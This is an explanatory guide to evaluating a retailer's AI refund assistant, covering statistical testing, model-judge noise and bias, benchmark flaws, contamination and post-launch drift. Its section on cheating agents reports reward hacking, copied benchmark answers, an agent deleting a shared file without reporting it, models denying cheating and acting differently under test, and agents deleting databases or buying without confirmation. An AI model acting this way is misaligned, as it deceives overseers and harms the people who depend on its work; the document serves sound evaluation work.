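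Stopping a test when the result looks good has the same effect. Suppose the retailer plans to run 500 requests, checks the results after every 100, and stops as soon as the difference between the versions is significant at 5%. If the versions are equally good, each check is another opportunity for chance alone to produce a significant difference, and the risk of a false alarm is about 14% over five checks and about 19% over ten. Adding more requests only when the first result is disappointing also raises the risk.

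The retailer can fix the number of requests in advance and look at the comparison only at the end. If it needs the option of stopping early, it can make each check stricter. Requiring significance at 1% at each of five checks keeps the overall risk of a false positive below 5%, but the retailer may miss some real improvements. It can still stop at any time if the assistant does something dangerous, because that decision doesn't depend on showing that one version scores higher.

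## Can a model be trusted to grade the answers?

The calculations for comparing two versions assume that every pass or fail grade is correct. But graders make mistakes that testing more requests doesn't remove.

### What each kind of grader can miss

| Grader | What it checks in the refund assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check by a program | The decision field contains "approved" | A correct answer in an unexpected form |
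| Check of the final state | The payment record shows one refund of the right amount | A broken rule or a rude reply that leaves the record correct |
| Person | The reply explains a refusal clearly and fairly | Most replies, because people are slow and expensive |
| Model judge | The same question, for thousands of replies | Bad replies that read well |

Programs are fast, cheap to run, and give the same result every time, so they should grade whatever they can. But they are rigid and can fail a good answer that the test didn't anticipate. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Similarly, a program that checks the payment record for a refund would fail a refund assistant that arranged an exchange because the customer preferred one.

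A person would recognise the better solution, but people disagree. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If two of the retailer's staff disagree about whether a scratched vase counts as damaged, the retailer has to clarify its policy before any grader can apply it.

A model judge receives the request, the reply and usually a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a verdict. It can handle unexpected wording, but it can't determine whether the assistant sent the money unless the harness also gives it the payment record.

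### A judge at temperature zero is not a fixed ruler

Teams often assume that a judge with its temperature set to zero will always give the same reply the same verdict. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this assumption on aisev, the Japan AI Safety Institute's open-source code for safety evaluations. The code called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Items near the pass mark flipped between pass and fail across 20 identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50%.

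Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not end them, as expected when logits shift on shared servers. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Even with top_k set to one, which forces greedy decoding, verdicts still varied on one or two of the seven borderline items. Seven borderline items can't show how common such cases are in a full test.

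*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often a model judge changes its verdict when it grades the same answer again. Four judges at temperature zero each graded the same stored answers ten times. On one benchmark, Arena-Hard, the judge decides whether a model's answer to each of 500 prompts beats a fixed reference answer, which makes 5,000 comparisons for ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of them, and on those, two gradings disagreed about 40% of the time. Over all comparisons, two gradings disagreed 4.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a team has to measure its own judge.

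A judge can also fail to give any verdict. In an early trial, Ayyagari's software found no readable verdict in about 24% of Gemini's responses, because Gemini reached the length limit before giving one. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. If the retailer's harness counted a missing verdict as a failure, the assistant's score would fall for reasons unrelated to its replies.

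### Noise averages out and bias does not

A judge's noise is the random variation in its verdicts on the same reply, and its bias is a tendency to err in the same direction each time. Grading a reply several times will reveal noise, such as when a judge passes a borderline reply only half the time. But if a judge passes a reply that wrongly refuses a request because the reply is long and polite, it will probably do so every time, so repeated grading won't reveal the error.

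A model judge can give different grades to the same answers. *Agaram 2.5B*, a 2026 report on a Tamil language model, describes a judge that graded one file of replies to 100 prompts four times at temperature zero and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. A team that graded once before a change and once after it could have seen an 11-point fall with no change in the replies. The average of the four passes, 51, is a steadier figure.

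Noise also averages out over a large test. In Ayyagari's study, with Gemini as the judge, the top three models were the same in all ten gradings, even though some individual grades flipped. But with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half the pairs of gradings, because several models were nearly tied. Kaplan found that most of the noise in his tests came from variation in the model's answers, not the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

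Measuring a judge's bias requires separating it from noise. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each judge the same pair of answers twice, then a third time with a change that should not matter, such as swapping the answers' positions. If a judge changed 4% of its verdicts when the prompt was repeated and 15% after the swap, its bias would be the extra 11 percentage points.

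Lukassen and colleagues tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 2026 judges hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, so the well-known order bias has nearly disappeared in them. It persists in typed decision models, a kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. These models were more consistent than the 2026 judges and cost 37 times less, but all eight tested were biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, so consistency is no evidence that a judge is right.

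*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of length bias depends on the judge model. Gemini and Llama judges preferred answers padded with filler, a Claude judge slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the longer answer was more complete, every judge usually chose it.

The evidence conflicts on whether models favour their own answers when grading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer to medical questions higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to familiar style or content rather than to a name. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on other kinds of text and found that eight favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it and three did neither. The tasks and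 measures differ, so both results may be right.

A judge can also favour models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges did this even with a written rubric. Ayyagari's Gemini judge was the only one of four to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, although some of the answers had been cut short, which may explain the difference. The retailer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different family than its assistant.

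Rewording a rubric can change a judge's verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave judges the same safety policy in different words. In one case, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge rated its behaviour unsafe all four times it was run. When the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy, the verdict changed to safe. Up to 43% of one judge's changed verdicts were on clear cases like this one.

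### Agreement with experts can hide the mistakes that matter

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that compared model judges with medical experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The figure depends heavily on how many experts the judge must agree with. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

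A judge can also agree with human graders on most replies and still be poor at catching bad ones. Suppose 900 of the refund assistant's 1,000 replies are good, and the judge passes 98% of the good replies and 40% of the bad ones. It agrees with a perfect human grader on 942 replies, or 94%, but passes 40 of the 100 bad ones. A judge that passed every reply would agree with the grader on 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the measured agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Here chance would give 83.8%, so kappa is (94.2 − 83.8) / (100 − 83.8), or 0.64, while the judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero.

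Strong model judges now often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judges' agreement (kappa) with the combined verdict of five experts was between 0.77 and 0.84 on three scores, within the range for pairs of experts. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. Astra did less well at judging whether an idea was sound, which was also the quality the experts agreed on least.

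When experts agree with each other only slightly more often than chance, matching their agreement rate is a weak test of a model judge. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge and an individual expert chose the same one of two research reports 68% of the time. Two experts made the same choice 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Refund decisions have clearer rules, so the retailer should expect higher agreement from its judge and check it on the retailer's own replies.

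### Correcting the score with human labels

A judge's average score can be corrected if the retailer knows two rates. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. If $\theta$ is the true success rate, the judge's pass rate will on average be

$$\text{observed}=\theta\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

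Solving for the true rate gives a formula that medical statisticians have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges:

$$\theta=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

The judge in the example passes 98% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.60. If it reports a success rate of 90%, the true rate is

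$$\frac{0.90+0.60-1}{0.98+0.60-1}=\frac{0.50}{0.58}=86.2\%$$

Out of 1,000 replies, about 862 are good, and the judge passes 845 of them. It also passes 55 of the 138 bad ones, so it passes 900 in total.

The size and direction of the error depend on how often the assistant is right. With this judge, an assistant that is right half the time would score 69%, and a perfect one would score 98%. The judge's score is too high whenever the assistant's true accuracy is below about 95%.

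To estimate the two rates, the retailer's staff label a sample of replies, and the judge grades the same ones. If people call 100 replies good and the judge passes 98 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 98%. Specificity comes from the replies that people call bad. Both are estimates from a small sample, so they add their own uncertainty:

$$SE=\frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

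Here $p$ is the judge's pass rate on $n$ replies, $q_1$ is its sensitivity, measured on $m_1$ good replies, and $q_0$ is its specificity, measured on $m_0$ bad ones. With 1,000 graded replies and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the standard error is 2.9 points. Without the correction it would be 0.9 points, but the estimate would be biased. Grading more replies shrinks only the first term, so even with unlimited graded replies the interval would extend 4.7 points either side of the estimate.

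In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around a judge's raw score almost never contained the true rate, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The correction applies only to the average, so the retailer still doesn't know which 55 of the 900 passed replies are bad.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error directly. The retailer takes a random sample of replies, has both people and the judge grade them, and uses the difference to correct the judge's score on the large set. If people pass 86% of the sample and the judge passes 90%, the retailer subtracts four percentage points. The table compares the options for 1,000 replies graded by the judge.

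| Method | Human labels | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | None | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| Correction formula | 100 good and 100 bad replies | 86% | 81% to 92% |
| People only | 200 random replies | 86% | 81% to 91% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 200 random replies | 86% | 82% to 90% |

In this example the correction formula does worse than ignoring the judge and using the 200 human labels alone. It also takes more work than the table shows, because staff would have to read about 725 random replies to find 100 bad ones. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to be worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even when the true success rate is 50%, the most favourable case. For an assistant that is right 86% of the time, both must exceed about 91%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from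 Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

Prediction-powered inference gives the narrowest interval here, but it requires a representative sample. If the retailer reused the 100 good and 100 bad replies, people would pass 50% and the judge 69%. Subtracting that 19-point difference from the judge's overall pass rate would give 71%, far below the true rate. The mix of good and bad replies doesn't affect the correction formula, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in those 200 replies as in the full set.

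Sometimes the retailer needs only to show that failures are rarer than some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into one on the share of replies the judge flags. Suppose failures must stay below 10%. At exactly 10%, this judge would flag 60% of the bad replies and 2% of the good ones, or 7.8% of all replies. To allow for chance, the limit must be stricter. With the same sample sizes and a 5% risk of approving an assistant that fails too often, the judge must flag fewer than about 5.2% of the 1,000 replies. If the retailer knew the judge's two rates exactly, instead of estimating them, the limit would be 6.4%. The paper found that having to estimate the rates made all the practical methods it compared substantially less able to detect good systems. Prediction-powered methods detected good systems more often than the paper's own method, but the paper's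 method shows which of the judge's errors is making them harder to detect.

### Comparing two versions with the same judge

Kaplan argues that a judge's bias cancels out when the same judge grades a model before and after a change, provided the bias stays the same. For pass rates, only the fixed part of the error cancels, so the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the judge above, a real improvement from 86% to 91% is measured as 2.9 points instead of 5.

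The judge's bias may also differ between versions. Suppose the new prompt produces longer, more confident replies, and the judge passes 60% of the bad ones instead of 40%. The judge's score would rise by 2.8 points with no improvement in the decisions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against using one set of human labels to correct the scores of several models by default. The retailer should have staff label some replies from each version.

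### When the provider updates or withdraws the judge

A provider may replace the judge model, and the new one may grade differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same research proposals, and found three ways a replacement can go wrong, each needing a different response.

| What changes | Example | What to do |
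|---|---|---|
| Every score moves by a similar amount | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5 | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| The order of the answers changes | Some answers that ranked lower now rank higher | Grade the old answers again |
| The scores stop telling answers apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

An average would have hidden the Mistral failure. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, but 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. On a set of code reviews, the same model could still distinguish good work from bad, so a judge has to pass a check on the kind of answer it will grade. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on a fixed set of answers before a new judge scores anything that matters. The categories in the table are not clear-cut. Even with Qwen, where they class the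 change as mainly a shift in scores, 37% of the top 30% changed, though random variation between gradings probably explains some of that.

Withdrawal of a judge model is harder to deal with because nobody can rerun the old judge. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the provider withdrew the older one during the study. A team can also end up with scores from two judges in one table. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade 16 models and Opus 4.8 to grade four others. Independent judges regraded 100 of the answers and agreed with the original verdicts 89% to 94% of the time. That is reassuring about large gaps between models, but if most of the disagreements went the same way, they could move a model's score by several points.

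If an assistant's score falls after launch, the assistant may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled. The current judge regrades some of them at regular intervals. Changes to the assistant can't affect these stored replies, so if the judge's verdicts move away from the human labels, the judge has changed. In tests that switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

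The retailer should therefore keep its labelled replies, along with the payment records and the version of the policy that applied. A new judge can grade them in minutes, so the retailer can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity without new human work. Staff need to label replies again only when the policy changes or the assistant starts writing replies unlike those in the set.

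## Do benchmark scores carry over to production?

Grading its own assistant's replies costs the retailer time and money. A public benchmark looks like a cheaper guide, because somebody else has already run the test. Suppose a model scores 80% on a customer-service benchmark, and the retailer expects it to handle 80% of refund requests correctly. That expectation is sound only if five things are true:

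- The benchmark's tasks resemble the requests that customers send.
- Its grader passes the replies that the retailer would accept and fails the others.
- The model did not see the answers during training.
- The retailer runs the same model in the same harness with the same settings.
- The model does the tasks as intended, without a shortcut that works only in the test.

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of agents' logs, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. They found that some scores were too high and others too low, so the retailer can't correct a public score just by taking a few points off.

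### Tasks that leave out part of the job

τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, is closer to the refund assistant's work than most benchmarks are, but only some of its customers argue after a refusal. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. They counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, the chance that all five runs of a task succeed, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, so the factor of four is rough. Still, a retailer that compared the two on pass^5 alone would have missed the difference.

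The customers' language also matters. *J-tau* (2026) is a Japanese version of τ-bench. On the tasks that needed no repairs, models tended to score lower in Japanese than in English.

Companies' own tests can also miss problems that appear in production. Rabanser and colleagues list three agents that had looked capable in internal assessments but failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

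### Graders that fail good answers and pass poor ones

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks before they knew of that work and found errors in 25. Twenty tasks appear on both lists. Of the 25 in the second audit, nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. In one of the faulty tasks, the customer asks to cancel a reservation whose date has already passed.

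When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks they had found faulty, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the models must have averaged only about 1.6% on those tasks. But the audit was designed to find good answers that the grader had rejected. It started from tasks that almost every agent failed, and its written procedure examined only failed runs, so any bad answers that the grader accepted would still be inflating the scores.

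The faults also hide differences between strong models, since no model can pass a task with a wrong answer key. *J-tau* reports that the best models scored substantially higher after its team repaired the faulty tasks. It also found a scoring fault in τ-bench that had inflated some models' scores.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a wrong answer key in τ²-Bench, a later version of the test. A customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly replies $708. The grader fails it because it checks for "1628", a total that includes the flights she has just cancelled.

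Software benchmarks offer evidence of the opposite error, where the grader accepts work that its users would reject. SWE-bench Verified passes a code change if the automated tests pass. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code also reads the change before merging it into the main version. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

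The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower than on the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

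Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others failed to fix the bug or broke something else in the program. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

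### Answers the model has already seen

A benchmark score also loses its meaning if the model learned the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had built in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks from an older set.

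One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task did not specify. For example, one test requires a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task describes a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

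About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are flawed in this way. A model working only from the descriptions would therefore struggle to score much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so further gains in ability could raise it only slightly.

The other reason was contamination. The tasks come from public software projects, which companies use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting that the task never explicitly asks for, and the model's reasoning included the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three reproduced parts of some solutions or descriptions. Given only the ID of one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact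 line numbers of the fix.

This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points that added to their scores. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but didn't say how much more likely. It recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of exposure when it questioned models the same way.

### The same model in a different harness

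Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2's score differed by almost 29 points between two harnesses. More recently, in February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, test environments and token limits for its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks scores on the benchmark. When it re-ran key models, their scores improved significantly. Because it changed all three at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

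Kirgis and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by the same group, in which improving the harness raised leading models' scores by as much as 20%. They also cite a case in which researchers raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the harness lacked. Companies tune their models to work with their own harnesses, so testing a model in a different harness may understate what it can do.

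Spending limits have a similar effect. Kirgis and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity tasks in which performance kept rising with the number of tokens the agent could use, up to 50 million. The refund assistant will have a much smaller budget per request. If the retailer also sets a lower reasoning effort than the testers did, its system will differ from the one on the leaderboard, even though the model has the same name.

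### Agents that cheat

An agent is reward hacking, or cheating, when it satisfies the grader without doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents do this. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 ordinary work scenarios, which it keeps private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

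| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Two models with the same benchmark score could have earned it in very different ways. Kirgis and colleagues cite web-browsing agents that found a benchmark's answers in a public data repository and copied them, and coding agents that looked up the later fix in the project's version history.

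An agent can look up a fix in the history only if somebody has already fixed the bug. Finding the fix does take some skill, and some people argue that a solution should count however the agent found it, but counting it rewards a method that doesn't work on new bugs. Similarly, a test of the refund assistant that counted closed tickets would reward closing them without paying anyone.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after its cybersecurity tests and found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating. The models described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs, and the rates of attempted cheating included 14.1%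 for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A more dependable method is to plant a shortcut and have a program record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) did this with tasks from Terminal-Bench. The retailer could add a tool to its test system that marks a refund as complete without paying it, then count how often the assistant uses the tool. This catches only the kinds of shortcut that somebody thought to plant, so staff should also read a sample of the logs.

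An agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, Help Net Security reported in November 2026.

### Where benchmarks remain useful

Benchmarks still have some value despite these problems. METR says it is not claiming that they carry no signal or that people should stop using them to compare models. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified was a strong signal of progress when it was new.

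METR's results also give some support to using benchmarks to rank models when the gap in scores is large. On the study's 95 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 51 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30, and maintainers accepted far more of 3.7 Sonnet's work. Smaller gaps were less informative. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share that maintainers accepted hardly rose. GPT-5 passed 61 tasks to Opus 4's 60, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

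This evidence is weak because it covers only five models on one benchmark, and the maintainers judged old bugs outside their normal routine. It suggests that the retailer can use a benchmark to reject models that score far below the others, but not to choose among those with the highest scores.

The retailer can check whether a benchmark's ranking holds for its own work by running several models on its own requests and comparing the two rankings. Three models are too few because they have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six. With five models, they would match one time in 120.

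Benchmarks are also useful for problems that a company can't easily test itself. A retailer is unlikely to build 25 scenarios that tempt an agent to cheat, so a public measure like Gray Swan's is worth consulting even if its scenarios don't involve refunds.

### Choosing requests for a private test set

The retailer can meet most of the five conditions by building a test from its own records. The tasks then come from its actual work, it writes the answers, and it runs the test on the system it will deploy.

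A test of a customer-service assistant should sample at random from every request in a recent period, including those the assistant passed to staff and those customers abandoned. A test built from complaints would contain too many failures. It would also miss refunds that the assistant wrongly approved, since customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't owed.

A plain random sample contains few of the rare requests. If 2% of requests are suspected fraud, a sample of 200 will include about four. The retailer can instead sort requests into types, draw the same number from each, and weight the results by each type's share of traffic. If $w_h$ is the share of type $h$, $p_h$ the success rate on it and $n_h$ the number of tasks, then

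$$\text{score}=\sum_h w_h\,p_h \qquad\qquad SE=\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{w_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

| Type of request | Share of traffic | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly within or outside the policy | 70% | 50 | 98% |
| Dates unclear or close to the limit | 18% | 50 | 80% |
| Damaged goods | 10% | 50 | 70% |
| Suspected fraud | 2% | 50 | 50% |

The plain average of the four rates, 74.5%, would be far too low. The weighted score is 91.0%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. A random sample of 200 would have had a standard error of about 2.0 points, so the retailer loses no precision and gets 50 tasks of every type.

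Weighting by traffic almost hides the rare types. If the assistant's success rate on suspected fraud fell from 50% to zero, the weighted score would drop by only one point. The retailer should therefore set a separate minimum success rate for each type where mistakes are expensive.

### Turning a past conversation into a task

Replaying a recording can't test a new model or prompt. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that instead cuts a recording at a decision point, has other models continue from there, and scores each continuation against a rubric.

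In one recording, an agent failed to install some software, and the error message listed three fixes. The agent tried none of them and got the same error again. Given the recording up to the error, Kimi K3 used one of the suggested fixes, while Claude Opus 4.8 first checked whether the software was already there.

The retailer could cut a conversation off just after the payment service times out and have the new version continue it, to see whether it checks the payment record or pays again. Steps that change a record deserve the most attention. Cuadron and colleagues found that each additional deviation in such a step cut an agent's odds of success by up to 92% on τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1. A 92% cut would leave odds of 0.32 to 1, or a 24% chance.

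A recording that is cut short tests one decision, and the new version might never have reached that point in the conversation. To test whole conversations, the retailer needs a copy of its order system and a model that plays the customer from written instructions. The instructions also need checking. In two of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues flagged, the simulated customer strayed from the plan, booking a new flight in one and cancelling instead of asking for a certificate in the other.

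### Settling the right answers and testing the grader

The retailer's past decisions on requests make an unreliable answer key. When METR had maintainers review changes that their own projects had merged, they accepted only 68%. It's better to have two members of staff decide each case separately under the written policy, and to drop any task on which they can't agree.

Models can help find faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the logs of failed runs, the policy and the answer key. GPT-5 caught 92% of the tasks that people had judged faulty, and Sonnet caught 96%. But about a third of the tasks that GPT-5 flagged, and about a quarter of those that Sonnet flagged, were sound, so a person has to check each flag. Staff should also read some successful runs, which this procedure skips.

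The retailer can test its grader by feeding it deliberately wrong answers. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) did this with a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, planting 7,384 detectable faults in the code. The official tests caught 83.1% of the faults overall. They missed 22.9% of the faults in code that handles the edges of the data, because the test data came in convenient sizes that never reached that code.

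For the refund assistant, staff could prepare payment records that show a refund on day 31, the right amount sent to the wrong card, or two payments for one order. If the grader passes any of these records, it would pass the same mistake in a real test. Staff should also give the grader some unusual but acceptable results, such as an exchange in place of a refund, to see if it wrongly fails them.

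### Privacy and keeping the set fresh

Customers' messages contain names, addresses and sometimes details about their health or families. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising logs and restricting access to them. The retailer can replace personal details with invented ones, using the same replacement everywhere so that the name in the message still matches the order. It should shift every date in a request by the same number of days, because the refund depends on the time since delivery. Software will miss some personal details in free text, so a person should read each request before adding it to the set.

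The retailer should also keep the test set off public sites and check that its contract bars the model provider from training on test requests. Otherwise the answers could end up in a future model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

The retailer's own team can also contaminate the test. If developers rewrite the prompt after every failure on the same 200 requests, the score will rise faster than the assistant improves on new requests. The team can develop with part of the set and save the rest for final checks. It should also regularly replace some tasks with recent requests, and run the current version on both the old and new tasks. If that version scores 91% on the old tasks and 87% on the new ones, the new tasks may be harder, and the team should not read the next version's lower score as a decline.

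### Checking the test against real outcomes

Results from a private test can still differ from live performance, so the retailer has to compare the two. Complaints and reversed payments are too one-sided for this comparison, which is also why they make a poor sample. Staff should instead review a random sample of live decisions without knowing what the test predicted.

Suppose the test predicted 91% accuracy, and staff find that 86% of 300 live decisions were right. The standard error is 2.0 points for the live figure and 2.7 points for the difference. The five-point gap is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance, and the retailer should review more decisions before rebuilding the test.

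If a larger sample confirms the gap, the retailer should compare success rates for each type of request. Perhaps damaged goods have risen from 10% to 20% of traffic and clear cases have fallen from 70% to 60%. If the success rates for each type stayed the same, the expected score would be 88.2%. The change in traffic would then explain 2.8 of the five points, and updating the weights would correct that part. But if staff find that the assistant gets only 55% of live damaged-goods requests right, compared with 70% in the test, the test requests are probably easier than the real ones. New weights can't fix that, so the retailer needs to draw new damaged-goods requests for the test.

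## Does a system that passed its tests stay the same after launch?

A private test shows how the refund assistant behaved on the day the retailer ran it. Even if the retailer changes nothing afterwards, the assistant may start refusing requests that it used to approve, because it depends on a model, software and data that other people control. Engineers call this drift, a change in a deployed system's behaviour over time that its operator did not intend.

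### What can change under one model name

Providers often sell a model under two kinds of name. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at a newer version without notice. A snapshot name refers to a dated version that should stay the same, and requesting a model by its snapshot name is called pinning the version. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

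Pinning fixes only the model's weights. Much else can change.

| What can change | Who changes it | What the retailer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind an alias | The provider | Pin a snapshot until the provider retires it |
| Serving code and hardware | The provider or hosting company | Nothing directly, unless it runs the model itself |
| Default settings, such as reasoning effort | The provider or a toolkit's maker | State the value in every request |
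| Prompts and other parts of the harness | The retailer's developers | Record which version handled each request |
| Refund policy and order data | Other departments | Record the policy in force at the time |
| Payment and order tools | The companies that run them | Repeat the tests after each update |
| Customers' requests | Customers | Grade a sample of live requests |

### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

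The best-known early evidence of drift comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that, without any edits, passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

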